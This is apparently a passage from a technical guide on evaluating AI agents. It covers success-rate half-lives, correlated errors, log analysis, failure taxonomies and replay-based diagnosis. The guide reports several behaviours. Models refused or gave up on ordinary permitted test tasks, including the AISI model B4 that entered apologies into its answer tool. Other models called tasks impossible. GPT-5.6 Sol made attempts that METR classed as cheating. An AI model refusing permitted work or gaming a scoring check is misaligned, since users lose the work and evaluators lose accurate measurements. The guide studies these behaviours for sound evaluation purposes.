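Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR had estimated how long each task takes a person and measured how often agents finished it. Ord found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fit the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the length of task it finishes half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a one-hour half-life would finish 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

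Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. If its chance of failing per minute were constant, it would have an 80% chance on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which has to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

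People seemed to do better than a constant hazard predicts. About half of them finished tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also suggested a more mundane explanation, that the human figures combine people of different ability, and a mixed group's success rate declines more slowly than any one person's would.

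In February 2026 he abandoned the constant-hazard model for AI agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Newer analyses had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to that model. A shape of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a shape below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. The estimated shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail at each later moment.

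Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion does not follow from the curves. METR's curve shows success on different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose, for example, that the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 30% chance.

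| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Apparent hazard in the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |

The agent only appears, on average, to become less likely to fail as it goes along, because the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy half. Zhao proves that when METR's curve is no steeper than a certain limit, a constant hazard combined with varied difficulty can reproduce it exactly, and so can a hazard that rises within each task. More data of the same kind would therefore not distinguish between these explanations. Ord had noted the possibility of such mixtures in a 2025 footnote.

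Repeated runs of the same task add information. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.3², or 45%. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 45% of the time. The match is no coincidence, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rose during each task, one long run would be riskier than two short ones, and the double-success rate at one hour would match the single-run rate at some length below two hours. Zhao's general formula is

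P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t)

where k is the shape of the hazard within a task. When k is 1, the matching length is 2t. When k is 2, meaning that the hazard rises, it is about 1.4t.

Zhao applied this to the individual runs in METR's two public data releases and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard in any model. In the older release, the estimates for the five strongest models suggested a rising hazard, even when the comparison used only runs from different batches. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

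Even the clearer results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. Runs of the same task must be independent, the mix of difficulty must be the same at every length, and a one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one. Tasks may instead become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, which would produce the same estimates. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on them as an open question. An evaluator should therefore be wary of using a half-life to predict success on a harmful task unlike those in METR's suite.

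### When errors come in clusters

An agent that has misunderstood the task may go wrong repeatedly, so errors at different steps are often not independent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) start from a model with independent errors but say that real errors are positively correlated for this reason. They say this correlation increases the variance in task success and leads them to expect reliability to decline faster than linearly as tasks get longer.

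It would be easy to infer that correlated errors push success below p^n. With the average error rate held fixed, they do the opposite. Take two steps, each with error rate ε. Adding the two error rates counts the runs with both errors twice, so

P(no error) = 1 − 2ε + P(errors at both steps)

If the errors are independent, the last term is ε², and the expression equals (1 − ε)². Positive correlation makes the last term larger, which raises the chance of an error-free run. With ε = 0.03, that chance is 94.1% if the errors are independent and 97% if they always occur together. The average number of errors per run is the same in both cases, but errors that occur together affect fewer runs.

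The same happens on longer tasks when the correlation comes from something that affects a whole run. Suppose half of an agent's runs go perfectly and the other half have a 94% chance of success at each step. The average success rate per step is still 97%, but success over 32 steps is about 57%, compared with 38% if errors were independent.

Repeated runs of one task show the same effect in real data. Khanal and colleagues cite results for GPT-4o on customer service tasks in a simulated shop, where it passed a single attempt 61% of the time and all eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and all the tasks equally hard, it would have passed all eight about 2% of the time.

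The result changes if ε is the error rate before anything has gone wrong, and each error makes further errors more likely. The chance of a run with no errors is still p^n, because the extra errors occur only in runs that already contain one. Success falls only on tasks where the agent could have recovered from a single error, because it now has more errors to repair. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. That fits a model in which errors lead to more errors, but the same gap would appear if failed edits were concentrated in harder tasks.

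Khanal and colleagues can still be right about variance. They measure how much pass rates differ between tasks, and if difficulty affects every step, long tasks will separate into those an agent nearly always passes and those it nearly always fails. Pass rates can vary more between tasks and still average higher than p^n.

When p is measured at the first step, success falls below p^n if accuracy declines during runs that are still free of errors. Sinha and colleagues found such a decline when they gave models a long but correct history. Later steps may also be harder. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to either effect. In tests of ten open-weight models, Khanal and colleagues found that the average partial-credit score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. They note that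 the time a task takes a person and the number of steps it takes an agent can differ considerably between fields.

### What compounding says about missing knowledge

The formula applies whatever causes the errors, so agents that fail for different reasons can have the same end-to-end success rate. An agent with a 97% chance of success at each of 32 steps finishes 38% of its runs. So does an agent that always succeeds on 31 steps but has only a 38% chance on the one that requires specialist judgement. A partner who catches mistakes would help the first agent a great deal and the second hardly at all, unless the partner had that judgement. Measuring success at each stage separately can distinguish the two agents.

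Several failures in a row are somewhat more informative. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, the chance of failing ten 32-step runs in a row is less than 1% for an agent with 97% accuracy per step, about 12% at 95% accuracy, and about 70% at 90%. Ten failures are therefore good evidence against very high accuracy at every step, but they are likely for an agent with 90% accuracy.

A score on knowledge questions cannot substitute for p, the agent's chance of success at each step. GPT-4o correctly answered about half of Ji and colleagues' open questions on hacking competitions, but many steps in a real task require no specialist knowledge, and an agent can sometimes look up a fact it lacks. Using a low question score as p would predict almost certain failure on any long task, and using a perfect score would predict that the agent never fails.

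Comparing tasks can show that length doesn't fully explain failure. GPT-5.6 Sol finished UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 runs. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would correspond to about 98.9% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, the model would have a 77% chance of finishing the 23-step simulation on each attempt and less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing ten times in a row, but it failed all ten attempts. Something other than the number of steps made the shorter simulation harder. Its additional security measures are an obvious possible cause, but the scores don't show whether the model lacked the knowledge to deal with them or used that knowledge badly.

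## Reading the logs to find why runs failed

To find out why GPT-5.6 Sol never finished UK AISI's second simulation, someone has to read the logs. That is manageable for ten runs, but a test programme can produce thousands of logs, many of them longer than a book chapter. Dubois and colleagues set out a procedure for collections of this size, which an evaluator can adapt to failed runs:

1. State the question.
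2. Collect the logs and choose a sample of runs.
3. Read the sample by hand.
4. Write definitions of the causes.
5. Scan all the logs for those causes, usually with a language model.
6. Check the scanner's labels against labels from people.
7. Report how common each cause is.

Evaluators need to go through these steps twice. The first pass looks for evaluation faults, and the second sorts the failures that remain.

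### The question and the sample

Logs can answer a precise question such as "How many failed runs hit a missing tool?", because a missing tool leaves a recognisable error message, but "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad. The evaluator also needs to know what the agent was working with, including its prompts, tools and token limit. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision too, since wrong scores often come from grading.

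To estimate how common a cause is, the evaluator should sample failed runs at random, but looking where trouble is likely is a quicker way to discover causes. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks that an agent passes on some attempts and fails on others, and cases where it failed an easy task but solved a harder one. They also include successful runs, because a success after very few steps may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. Some logs need to be read in full, but for others the beginning and end are enough.

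A small random sample of failed runs can miss a cause of failure entirely. If a broken tool causes 10% of failures, a sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of including none of those failures (0.9^30). If it causes 5%, the chance is about 21%. An evaluator who reads 30 logs and finds no broken tool can therefore rule out that one causes well over 10% of failures, but not that one causes 5%.

### Removing evaluation faults

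UK AISI checked a set of its own cyber tests in this way in 2025. It ran nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 tasks of the kind used in hacking competitions. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 logs. The newest models from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

Researchers read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, then plotted simple measures such as the number of messages in each log. About 30% of the logs from the model AISI calls B4 were around 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were apologies for not complying, which B4 usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks the model had not tried.

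A fault of this size can change a score substantially. If B4 had passed 20% of all its attempts (an invented figure), it would have passed about 29% of those it engaged with (20/70). Even this corrected figure would be right only if B4 refused easy and hard tasks equally often.

Three other models gave up more gradually. After an initial attempt, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote out instructions for the user to follow, which AISI calls a soft refusal. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a summary of the study, two models called a tool in fewer than half of their messages, although their instructions required a tool call every turn.

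AISI does not claim that the models would have solved more tasks without these problems, because it did not fix them and rerun the tests. A model may give up because it lacks the ability to go further. When AISI scanned ten tasks that no model had solved, the newest model from each of the two developers showed almost no soft refusals, so the share of failures that soft refusals explain may depend heavily on the model's age. But the scans covered only the models' commentary, and one of the two models wrote none in more than three-quarters of its messages.

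Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which other faults lowered scores. In some benchmarks, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in METR's task suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

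Their work on τ-Bench Airline, where half of the tasks turned out to be faulty, shows how to search for such problems. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often, since difficulty is unlikely to make strong agents do worse than weak ones. They then gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the reference answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the answer deserved to pass. Afterwards they checked each task by hand. They later discovered that another group had already found many of the same errors.

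Sometimes it is unclear whether the test or the agent caused a failure. A missing program is a fault in the test if the test's author meant it to be there. But real computers also lack programs, and a capable agent would install the missing one or work around it. One workable rule is to ask whether the same tools, instructions and limits would also have stopped a competent person. If so, the evaluator should repair the test and run it again. Otherwise, the failure is the agent's.

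The share of failures that this first pass removes varies widely. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled the decisive failure in 170 failed runs from several agent systems. Four of their nine labels cover causes that often lie outside the agent: an incomplete request, a request for which no tool exists, a block by safety rules or access restrictions, and a system outage. These account for 41% of failures in a set of simulated shop conversations, but 4% in a mixed set drawn from earlier studies.

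### Writing definitions and scanning

Dubois and colleagues built a scanner for refusals as a worked example. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models refused in so many ways that the search missed clear cases. They then defined four outcomes: the agent earnestly tries, it shows some refusal but makes real progress, it avoids the task without refusing, or it refuses persistently and never tries. A language model read each log and assigned it one of these outcomes.

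They compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's labels on 400 logs. On whether a log contained a refusal at all, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged logs that really contain a refusal with the share of real refusals that the scanner flags, and 1 is perfect. The scanner chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. (The write-up names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner, so it is unclear which model earned these scores.)

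After seeing the results, they widened the definition of avoidance to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it cannot be solved, and checked the new version against the same logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on logs that weren't used to write the definitions, where possible, because a definition adjusted to one set of logs will fit that set better than new ones. When the aim is to explain failures, the wider definition can also lead an evaluator to remove real failures as refusals, because an agent may call a task unsolvable when it has run out of ideas.

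A few precautions make scanners more reliable:

- Give examples of what counts and what does not, and include an "other" label so that unexpected causes come to light.
- Make the scanner point to the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the log.
- Explain that the scanner's job is to grade a finished log. Scanners sometimes start doing the task themselves, or refuse to analyse the content, which is an obvious risk when the task is harmful.

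How much of a log to scan at once depends on the suspected cause of failure. AISI got more reliable results by showing GPT-4.1 one message at a time than by showing it whole logs. Checking 90 logs for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100 at the same rate. A single message can show a malformed command or a request for help, but it can't show that the agent has forgotten something it found 200 messages earlier.

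*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning whose logs often exceed 10,000 lines, uses two passes to find causes spread across a run. A language model first condenses each failed run into a short structured summary, and a separate pass then uses the summary to assign one missing ability. The evaluator can change the list of abilities and repeat the second pass without summarizing the logs again. The summary may omit the small mistake that mattered, so the second pass can consult the full log when a summary is ambiguous.

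Scanners seem to do worse on causes than on refusals. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a language model sorted failed attempts to find weaknesses in the Linux kernel, separating agents' own failures from limitations of the written guidance they had received. Human checkers confirmed 80.5% of its labels. In response to the worry that a scanner is just another unreliable model, Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That argument is convincing for refusals but less so for causes, because naming a cause means judging what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

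### METR's three categories

An evaluator can sort the remaining failures with METR's 2024 scheme, which divides them by how easily a developer could fix them. Spurious failures seem easy to fix in a way that works across tasks, with a little more training or a better scaffold. For example, an agent might submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. (METR also counts refusals and software bugs as spurious, so this category overlaps with evaluation faults.) Real failures suggest a limitation of the model and have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others, such as telling an agent to hurry when it runs out of budget because it checks every step too carefully.

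METR gives three criteria for spurious failures caused by an agent's behaviour rather than by bugs. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no subject expertise or special knowledge of the task, should be able to spot and correct the failure. A language model should be able to learn to recognise it. The failure should also recur and mostly go in the same direction, as when an agent always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. METR offered these criteria as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories are distinct.

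METR then applied the scheme to GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, on tasks that included software, cybersecurity and research. It classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and 6 as tradeoffs (4%). If the runs were a random sample of independent failures, the margin of error on the spurious share would be about eight percentage points.

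METR also sorted the mistakes into 17 types. Bad reasoning was the most common (28%), followed by flawed plans (16%), submitting too early (12%), bad code (10%) and misreading results (8%). When METR corrected one kind of spurious mistake by hand in ten failed runs, four of the runs succeeded. These figures describe a 2024 model with a simple scaffold, so they don't show how many of a current model's failures are spurious.

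Later studies have sorted failures into different categories. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 software problems that at least one of three coding tools had failed to fix. (Liu, Liu and colleagues are not the team behind ABC-Bench.) *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) covers 200 failed runs by five systems that test computer security through simulated attacks. The table compares both studies with METR's results and those of Barke and colleagues.

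| Study | Failures | Main results | Where missing subject knowledge goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 152 runs by GPT-4o | 51% spurious, 45% real, 4% tradeoffs | Mostly in "real" |
| Liu and colleagues | 150 software problems | About 65% flawed reasoning, 25% knowledge deficiency, 10% trouble with the environment | In "knowledge deficiency", along with missing facts about the code at hand |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 runs from varied systems | Misreading a tool's output caused 21% to 34%, depending on the setting | No category of its own |
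| *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* | 200 runs by five systems | 42% "capability gaps", 58% "complexity barriers" | In "capability gaps", along with faulty commands |

In the penetration-testing study, a typical "capability gap" is an agent that describes the right approach and then issues a malformed command. Better engineering can fix this, so despite its name, it is closer to a spurious failure than to one of METR's real failures. The 42% and METR's 45% therefore measure nearly opposite things.

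The 25% that Liu and colleagues trace to missing knowledge includes cases where the agent overlooked related parts of the codebase, which it could have found in the files available to it. The share due to missing subject knowledge must therefore be smaller, but they do not give a separate figure.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests that even the clearest cases can be misread. An agent had to pass security settings to a database program and put them on the command line, where the program does not look for them. The annotators attributed this to insufficient knowledge of the program. Liu and colleagues later added a reviewer, a second copy of the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and it explained the correct method for the same problem. So the model apparently already had the knowledge, unless the reviewer's instructions, which described the types of failure found earlier, gave it a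 hint.

A log can show that an agent did not use a fact, but not whether the model knew it. To check, the evaluator can ask the model the paired question in a fresh conversation. The evaluator can also supply the missing part and see whether the agent still fails. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web-browsing agents received high-level plans written by people and still finished only 36.4% of their tasks, so lack of a good plan could not have been their only problem.

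### Sorting by who could repair the failure

METR counts both forgetting the goal and lacking subject knowledge as "real" failures. This makes sense for METR's purpose of estimating what a model could do alone after more development, because neither failure has an easy fix that works on every task. But the difference matters to a person using the agent. Anybody can remind the agent of its goal in one sentence, while missing subject knowledge has to come from somebody who has it, and a novice turned to the agent because they don't.

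A forgotten goal meets part of METR's test for a spurious failure, since an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct it. METR does not report how many of GPT-4o's 68 real failures were of this sort. A safety argument about novices depends on how many of the 68 a novice partner could have repaired, which might be most of them or hardly any.

Evaluators therefore need a second sorting, by who could have repaired the failure. The examples in the table come from the tariff task.

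| Who could repair it | Example | Signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone attentive | The agent adds up ten of the twelve bills | It repeats a failing command, contradicts something it found earlier, reports success after an error message, drops part of its instructions, or stops with most of its budget left |
| A skilled person | The agent leaves out the standing charge | Its commands work but its method is wrong, it passes over a decisive result, or it cannot choose between several leads |
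| Nobody available | The answer depends on prices that the supplier has not published | Experts who read the log cannot suggest a better next step, or the task needs information or equipment that the user cannot get |

To choose a row, the labeller can write the shortest message that would have put the agent back on track. Anyone attentive could have written "You have read only ten of the twelve bills", but "Add the standing charge" requires knowledge of tariffs. The labeller should write the message using only the log up to the mistake, without seeing the solution, because a mistake looks obvious to someone who already knows the answer. Better still, the evaluator can give some logs to people without subject training and see which mistakes they catch.

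What "nobody available" means depends on the threat. A novice working alone has no skilled partner, so the failures in the middle row cannot be repaired either, but a well-funded group can hire the skilled person. It is best to record the skill each repair requires and then judge, for each threat, whether someone with that skill is available. The same labels can then serve several threats.

The signs in the table are only clues, and how a run ends can be a particularly poor one. In *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that work out how compiled programs function, 50% of 852 failed runs exhausted their budget, 25% ended when the agent gave up, 19% hit a limit on rounds of planning and 4% ended in tool errors. A stage-by-stage comparison of solved and unsolved runs found that the main obstacle was comprehension. The failing agents recovered a program's overall structure but not the details they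 needed. A partner would need skill to help with that, whereas anyone could supply the extra budget or persistence that most of the endings suggest was missing.

How a failed run ended also reflected the agent's habits. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Opus ran out of budget in 85% of its. An agent stuck in a loop may not know another method, so a loop is just as ambiguous.

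### Runs with several causes

Long runs often have several causes of failure, though most of this sorting assumes one per run. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, and 68% of those runs had at least two. Many were consequences of earlier failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) likewise describes how one failed step can cascade into the symptoms a reader notices first.

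Barke and colleagues deal with this by marking every failure in a run and then choosing the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. That is a good rule for finding where a run went wrong. They call such a failure "unrecoverable", but the log shows only that this agent, working alone, did not recover from it, and a partner might have.

Whether a mistake recurs also matters. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) distinguishes an isolated error from a weakness that persists across dependent actions, and notes that a flaw in one part of a plan may not be the main reason the whole run failed. A partner can fix an isolated error with one message but has to supervise the agent constantly if the weakness persists.

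When judging whether a person could have rescued a run, the label should reflect the hardest fix the run needed. If a run contains three slips that anyone could correct and one point where the agent needed expert judgement, an attentive novice could not have rescued it.

The log may not show the hardest repair the run needed, because a run that fails early never reaches the later steps. The agent that lost two bills might also have forgotten the standing charge if it had got far enough to compare tariffs. Labels from logs therefore tend to understate the skill a partner would need. An evaluator can correct this only by getting the agent past the early failure.

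### When labellers disagree

Two people who read the same log will sometimes name different causes. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 85% of runs and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

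Neither Liu and colleagues nor Barke and colleagues measured whether people can agree on which failures come from missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues report good agreement on their software failures, with scores of 0.72 to 0.77 and fewer than 8% of cases needing a group discussion to settle. But those scores cover the type of failure and the step where it happened, not the underlying cause, so the shares they give for causes (65%, 25% and 10%) have no agreement score. Barke and colleagues also report good agreement, 0.89 on 30 runs that three people labelled independently, but they have no label for missing subject knowledge.

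Measuring agreement also takes a lot of time. Annotators for Barke and colleagues spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each run, and Liu and colleagues needed about 720 hours of work, including the time to develop their categories.

If the labellers still disagree about why some runs failed, the evaluator should report a range. For example, if both labellers attribute 20 of 100 failures to missing knowledge and disagree about another 15, the range is 20% to 35%. An argument that the model would not help novices should use the lower figure and assume that an attentive novice might have repaired the disputed runs.

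### Reporting the rates

A scanner's errors distort the rates it produces, and the validation set makes it possible to correct them. Suppose the scanner catches 90% of knowledge deficits but also applies the label to 10% of other failures. If it labels 25% of the runs as knowledge deficits, the true share x satisfies

0.25 = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

which gives about 19%. The false labels matter most for rare causes. With no knowledge deficits at all, this scanner would still report 10%.

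The evaluator should also state how many different tasks the failures come from. Ten failed runs of one task may all be due to a single obstacle, while the same mistake on ten different tasks points to a habit of the agent. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which gathers 1,244 explained failures from ten benchmarks, treats this distinction as one of the main difficulties of diagnosis. A habit can look different from task to task. For example, an agent may analyse data without saving the spreadsheet in one task and query a database without saving the results in another. In both cases, it finished the work but failed to deliver it.

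The report should also state the rule for counting doubtful runs, because it can greatly change the result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time was 11.3 hours if attempts METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. For refusals and broken tools, an evaluator can likewise give the pass rate with the affected runs counted as failures and with those runs excluded.

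Finally, Kirgis and colleagues advise checking how often each label appears in successful runs as well as failed ones. If an agent repeats commands in 40% of its failed runs and 38% of its successful ones, repetition probably explains little. A large difference is more informative, but hard tasks could still cause both the repetition and the failure. They advise against causal claims without an experiment. For a single failed run, the obvious experiment is to correct the suspect step and let the agent continue.

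## Changing one step and rerunning to test the diagnosis

Labeling a failed run "lost two bills" implies that the agent would have found the right tariff if it had kept all twelve. That is a hypothesis about a run that never took place, so nobody can confirm it from the log.

One reason for doubt is that a failure often becomes visible long after the error that caused it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". Later steps build on the error and can look worse than the error. In one of their examples, a web-browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, then makes recovery attempts that also go wrong. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, describe a less obvious case, in which a team of agents counted the films that appeared in two rankings. The team received the right table at step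 12, an agent overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the team gave the total as five instead of six at step 19.

The other reason is luck, since an agent may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of a set of office tasks on its first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again from the start. When they restarted those three runs partway through without changing anything, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. If an evaluator had corrected a step in one of these runs, the agent would probably have succeeded even if the correction had no effect.

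The evaluator is looking for the decisive error, which Deng and colleagues define as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would make the run succeed. Not every failure has an obvious one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer service runs to find the earliest action that made the goal impossible to reach. Only 66 runs (11%) contained such an action. In the others, the agent had stopped with the task unfinished but still possible, so a correction at the end might have been enough. The agents were weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, and stronger agents may fail differently.

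### Rerunning from the suspect step

Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis in five steps, which an evaluator can follow for any task whose environment can be restored:

1. Restore the environment to its exact state just before the suspect step.
2. Replace that one action and let the same agent continue alone to the end.
3. Repeat this several times, because the agent's later choices vary.
4. Go back to the same point, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue alone the same number of times.
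5. Compare the two success rates.

effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis used five reruns of each kind. Their simulated online shop always responds to the same action in the same way, so they could restore a state by repeating every recorded action and checking that each response matched the original exactly.

One of their runs shows why the unchanged reruns matter. An agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and then email the customer. Its refunds were correct, but the required email was missing or incomplete. The researchers asked 13 models to name one step in the 44-step log and replace it. These are three of the answers:

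| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one more order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Increase a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Without the last column, an evaluator could easily blame step 42. If the evaluator had made a harmless change there, such as rewording the reason for the refund, about three of the five reruns would have succeeded, as many as after the correction at step 34. But the refund at step 42 was already right. The reruns would have succeeded because the agent wrote its email again at the next step and often got it right. At step 43, the unchanged reruns began with the faulty email already sent, and only one of the five recovered.

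Five reruns is also a small sample. If the lookup at step 34 made no difference, the chance that all three successes would land in the group that had it is still 1 in 12. For the better email, with six successes split five to one, the chance is about 1 in 42. Smaller effects need more reruns. A split of 6 in 10 against 2 in 10 is also roughly a 1-in-12 result, whereas 12 in 20 against 4 in 20 is about 1 in 90.

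An agent's chance of succeeding on an unchanged rerun depends on the step where the rerun starts. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely escaped when they restarted it just before its first irreversible action. Its average success rate was 3.5% from that point and 27.7% from steps picked at random. The unchanged reruns therefore have to start at the same step as the changed ones.

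### METR's experiment with GPT-4o

METR tried an early version of this method in 2024, on some of the failed GPT-4o runs that it had sorted into real and spurious failures. It chose ten runs, from five tasks, in which the agent suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support, often just before it submitted an answer. METR rewound the environment to that point, had GPT-4o propose several next actions, and continued with the first one without the mistake. It repeated this whenever the mistake recurred. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the agent kept trying the same action, or nearly the same one, until it ran out of tokens.

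Every replacement action came from GPT-4o, and METR only chose which one to keep. The four successes therefore point to an execution deficit, because the model could produce a sound next step but did not do so reliably. Choosing did not seem to take much expertise, since GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, spotted the unsupported conclusion in all 20 cases METR gave it. The three repetitive runs had a second problem that the first had hidden.

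METR does not mention any unchanged reruns in its account of the experiment, so luck may explain some of the successes. If an unchanged rerun had a 10% chance of success, ten reruns would produce four or more successes only about 1% of the time. If the chance were 27.7%, the rate Canale and Soulis found from random steps, they would do so 29% of the time. METR had picked tasks on which it expected many spurious failures, and an agent may well pass such tasks on another attempt.

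### How well models find the decisive error

An evaluator with hundreds of failed runs can't rerun each one from every step, so it would help if a model could suggest where to look. The benchmark Who&When (2025) tests how well models can find the decisive error in 184 failed runs by teams of agents, using errors marked by annotators. The best accuracy when the benchmark came out was only 14.2%, according to *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026).

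*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to *Who&When*, has 12,326 failed runs with a known error step. Its creators exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run and then injected one error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Deng and colleagues tested three 2026 models on all of *Who&When* and on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*. They compared simple ways of asking a model to judge a log with their own method, which traces how later steps use earlier results.

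| Result | Simple prompting | Deng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, Who&When | 15–38% | 49–53% |
| Within three steps, Who&When | 59–73% | 69–72% |
| Exact step, Who&When Pro | 64–72% | 76–80% |
| Type of error, Who&When Pro | 24–28% | 34–41% |

Models have clearly improved since 2025, and even simple prompting usually gets them close to the marked step. But the last row matters most for separating missing knowledge from failed execution, because a model that names the right step still usually misidentifies the kind of error. Evaluators shouldn't rely on a model alone to make that distinction.

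The higher scores on Who&When Pro may also overstate how well models find errors, because injected errors can leave traces that ordinary mistakes do not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of its runs, all by one kind of agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately, without comparing steps, found it in all 311. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones.

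General-purpose models don't seem to depend on these traces. The models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers did depend on them, and lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added harmless text after the error. An evaluator who buys or trains a tool for finding errors should therefore test it on natural failures.

Even cruder shortcuts score well on some benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, but did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by scoring models on whether their corrections work. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, the average effect of its corrections fell from 45 points to 28.

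Their 13 models produced average effects of 32 to 51 points on 62 repeatable failures, and the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. No model repaired five of the failures. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models' choice of step, on 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Asked twice about the same runs, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step 74% of the time. These results support using models to shortlist suspect steps, which the evaluator then tests by rerunning.

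### Rules that blame different steps

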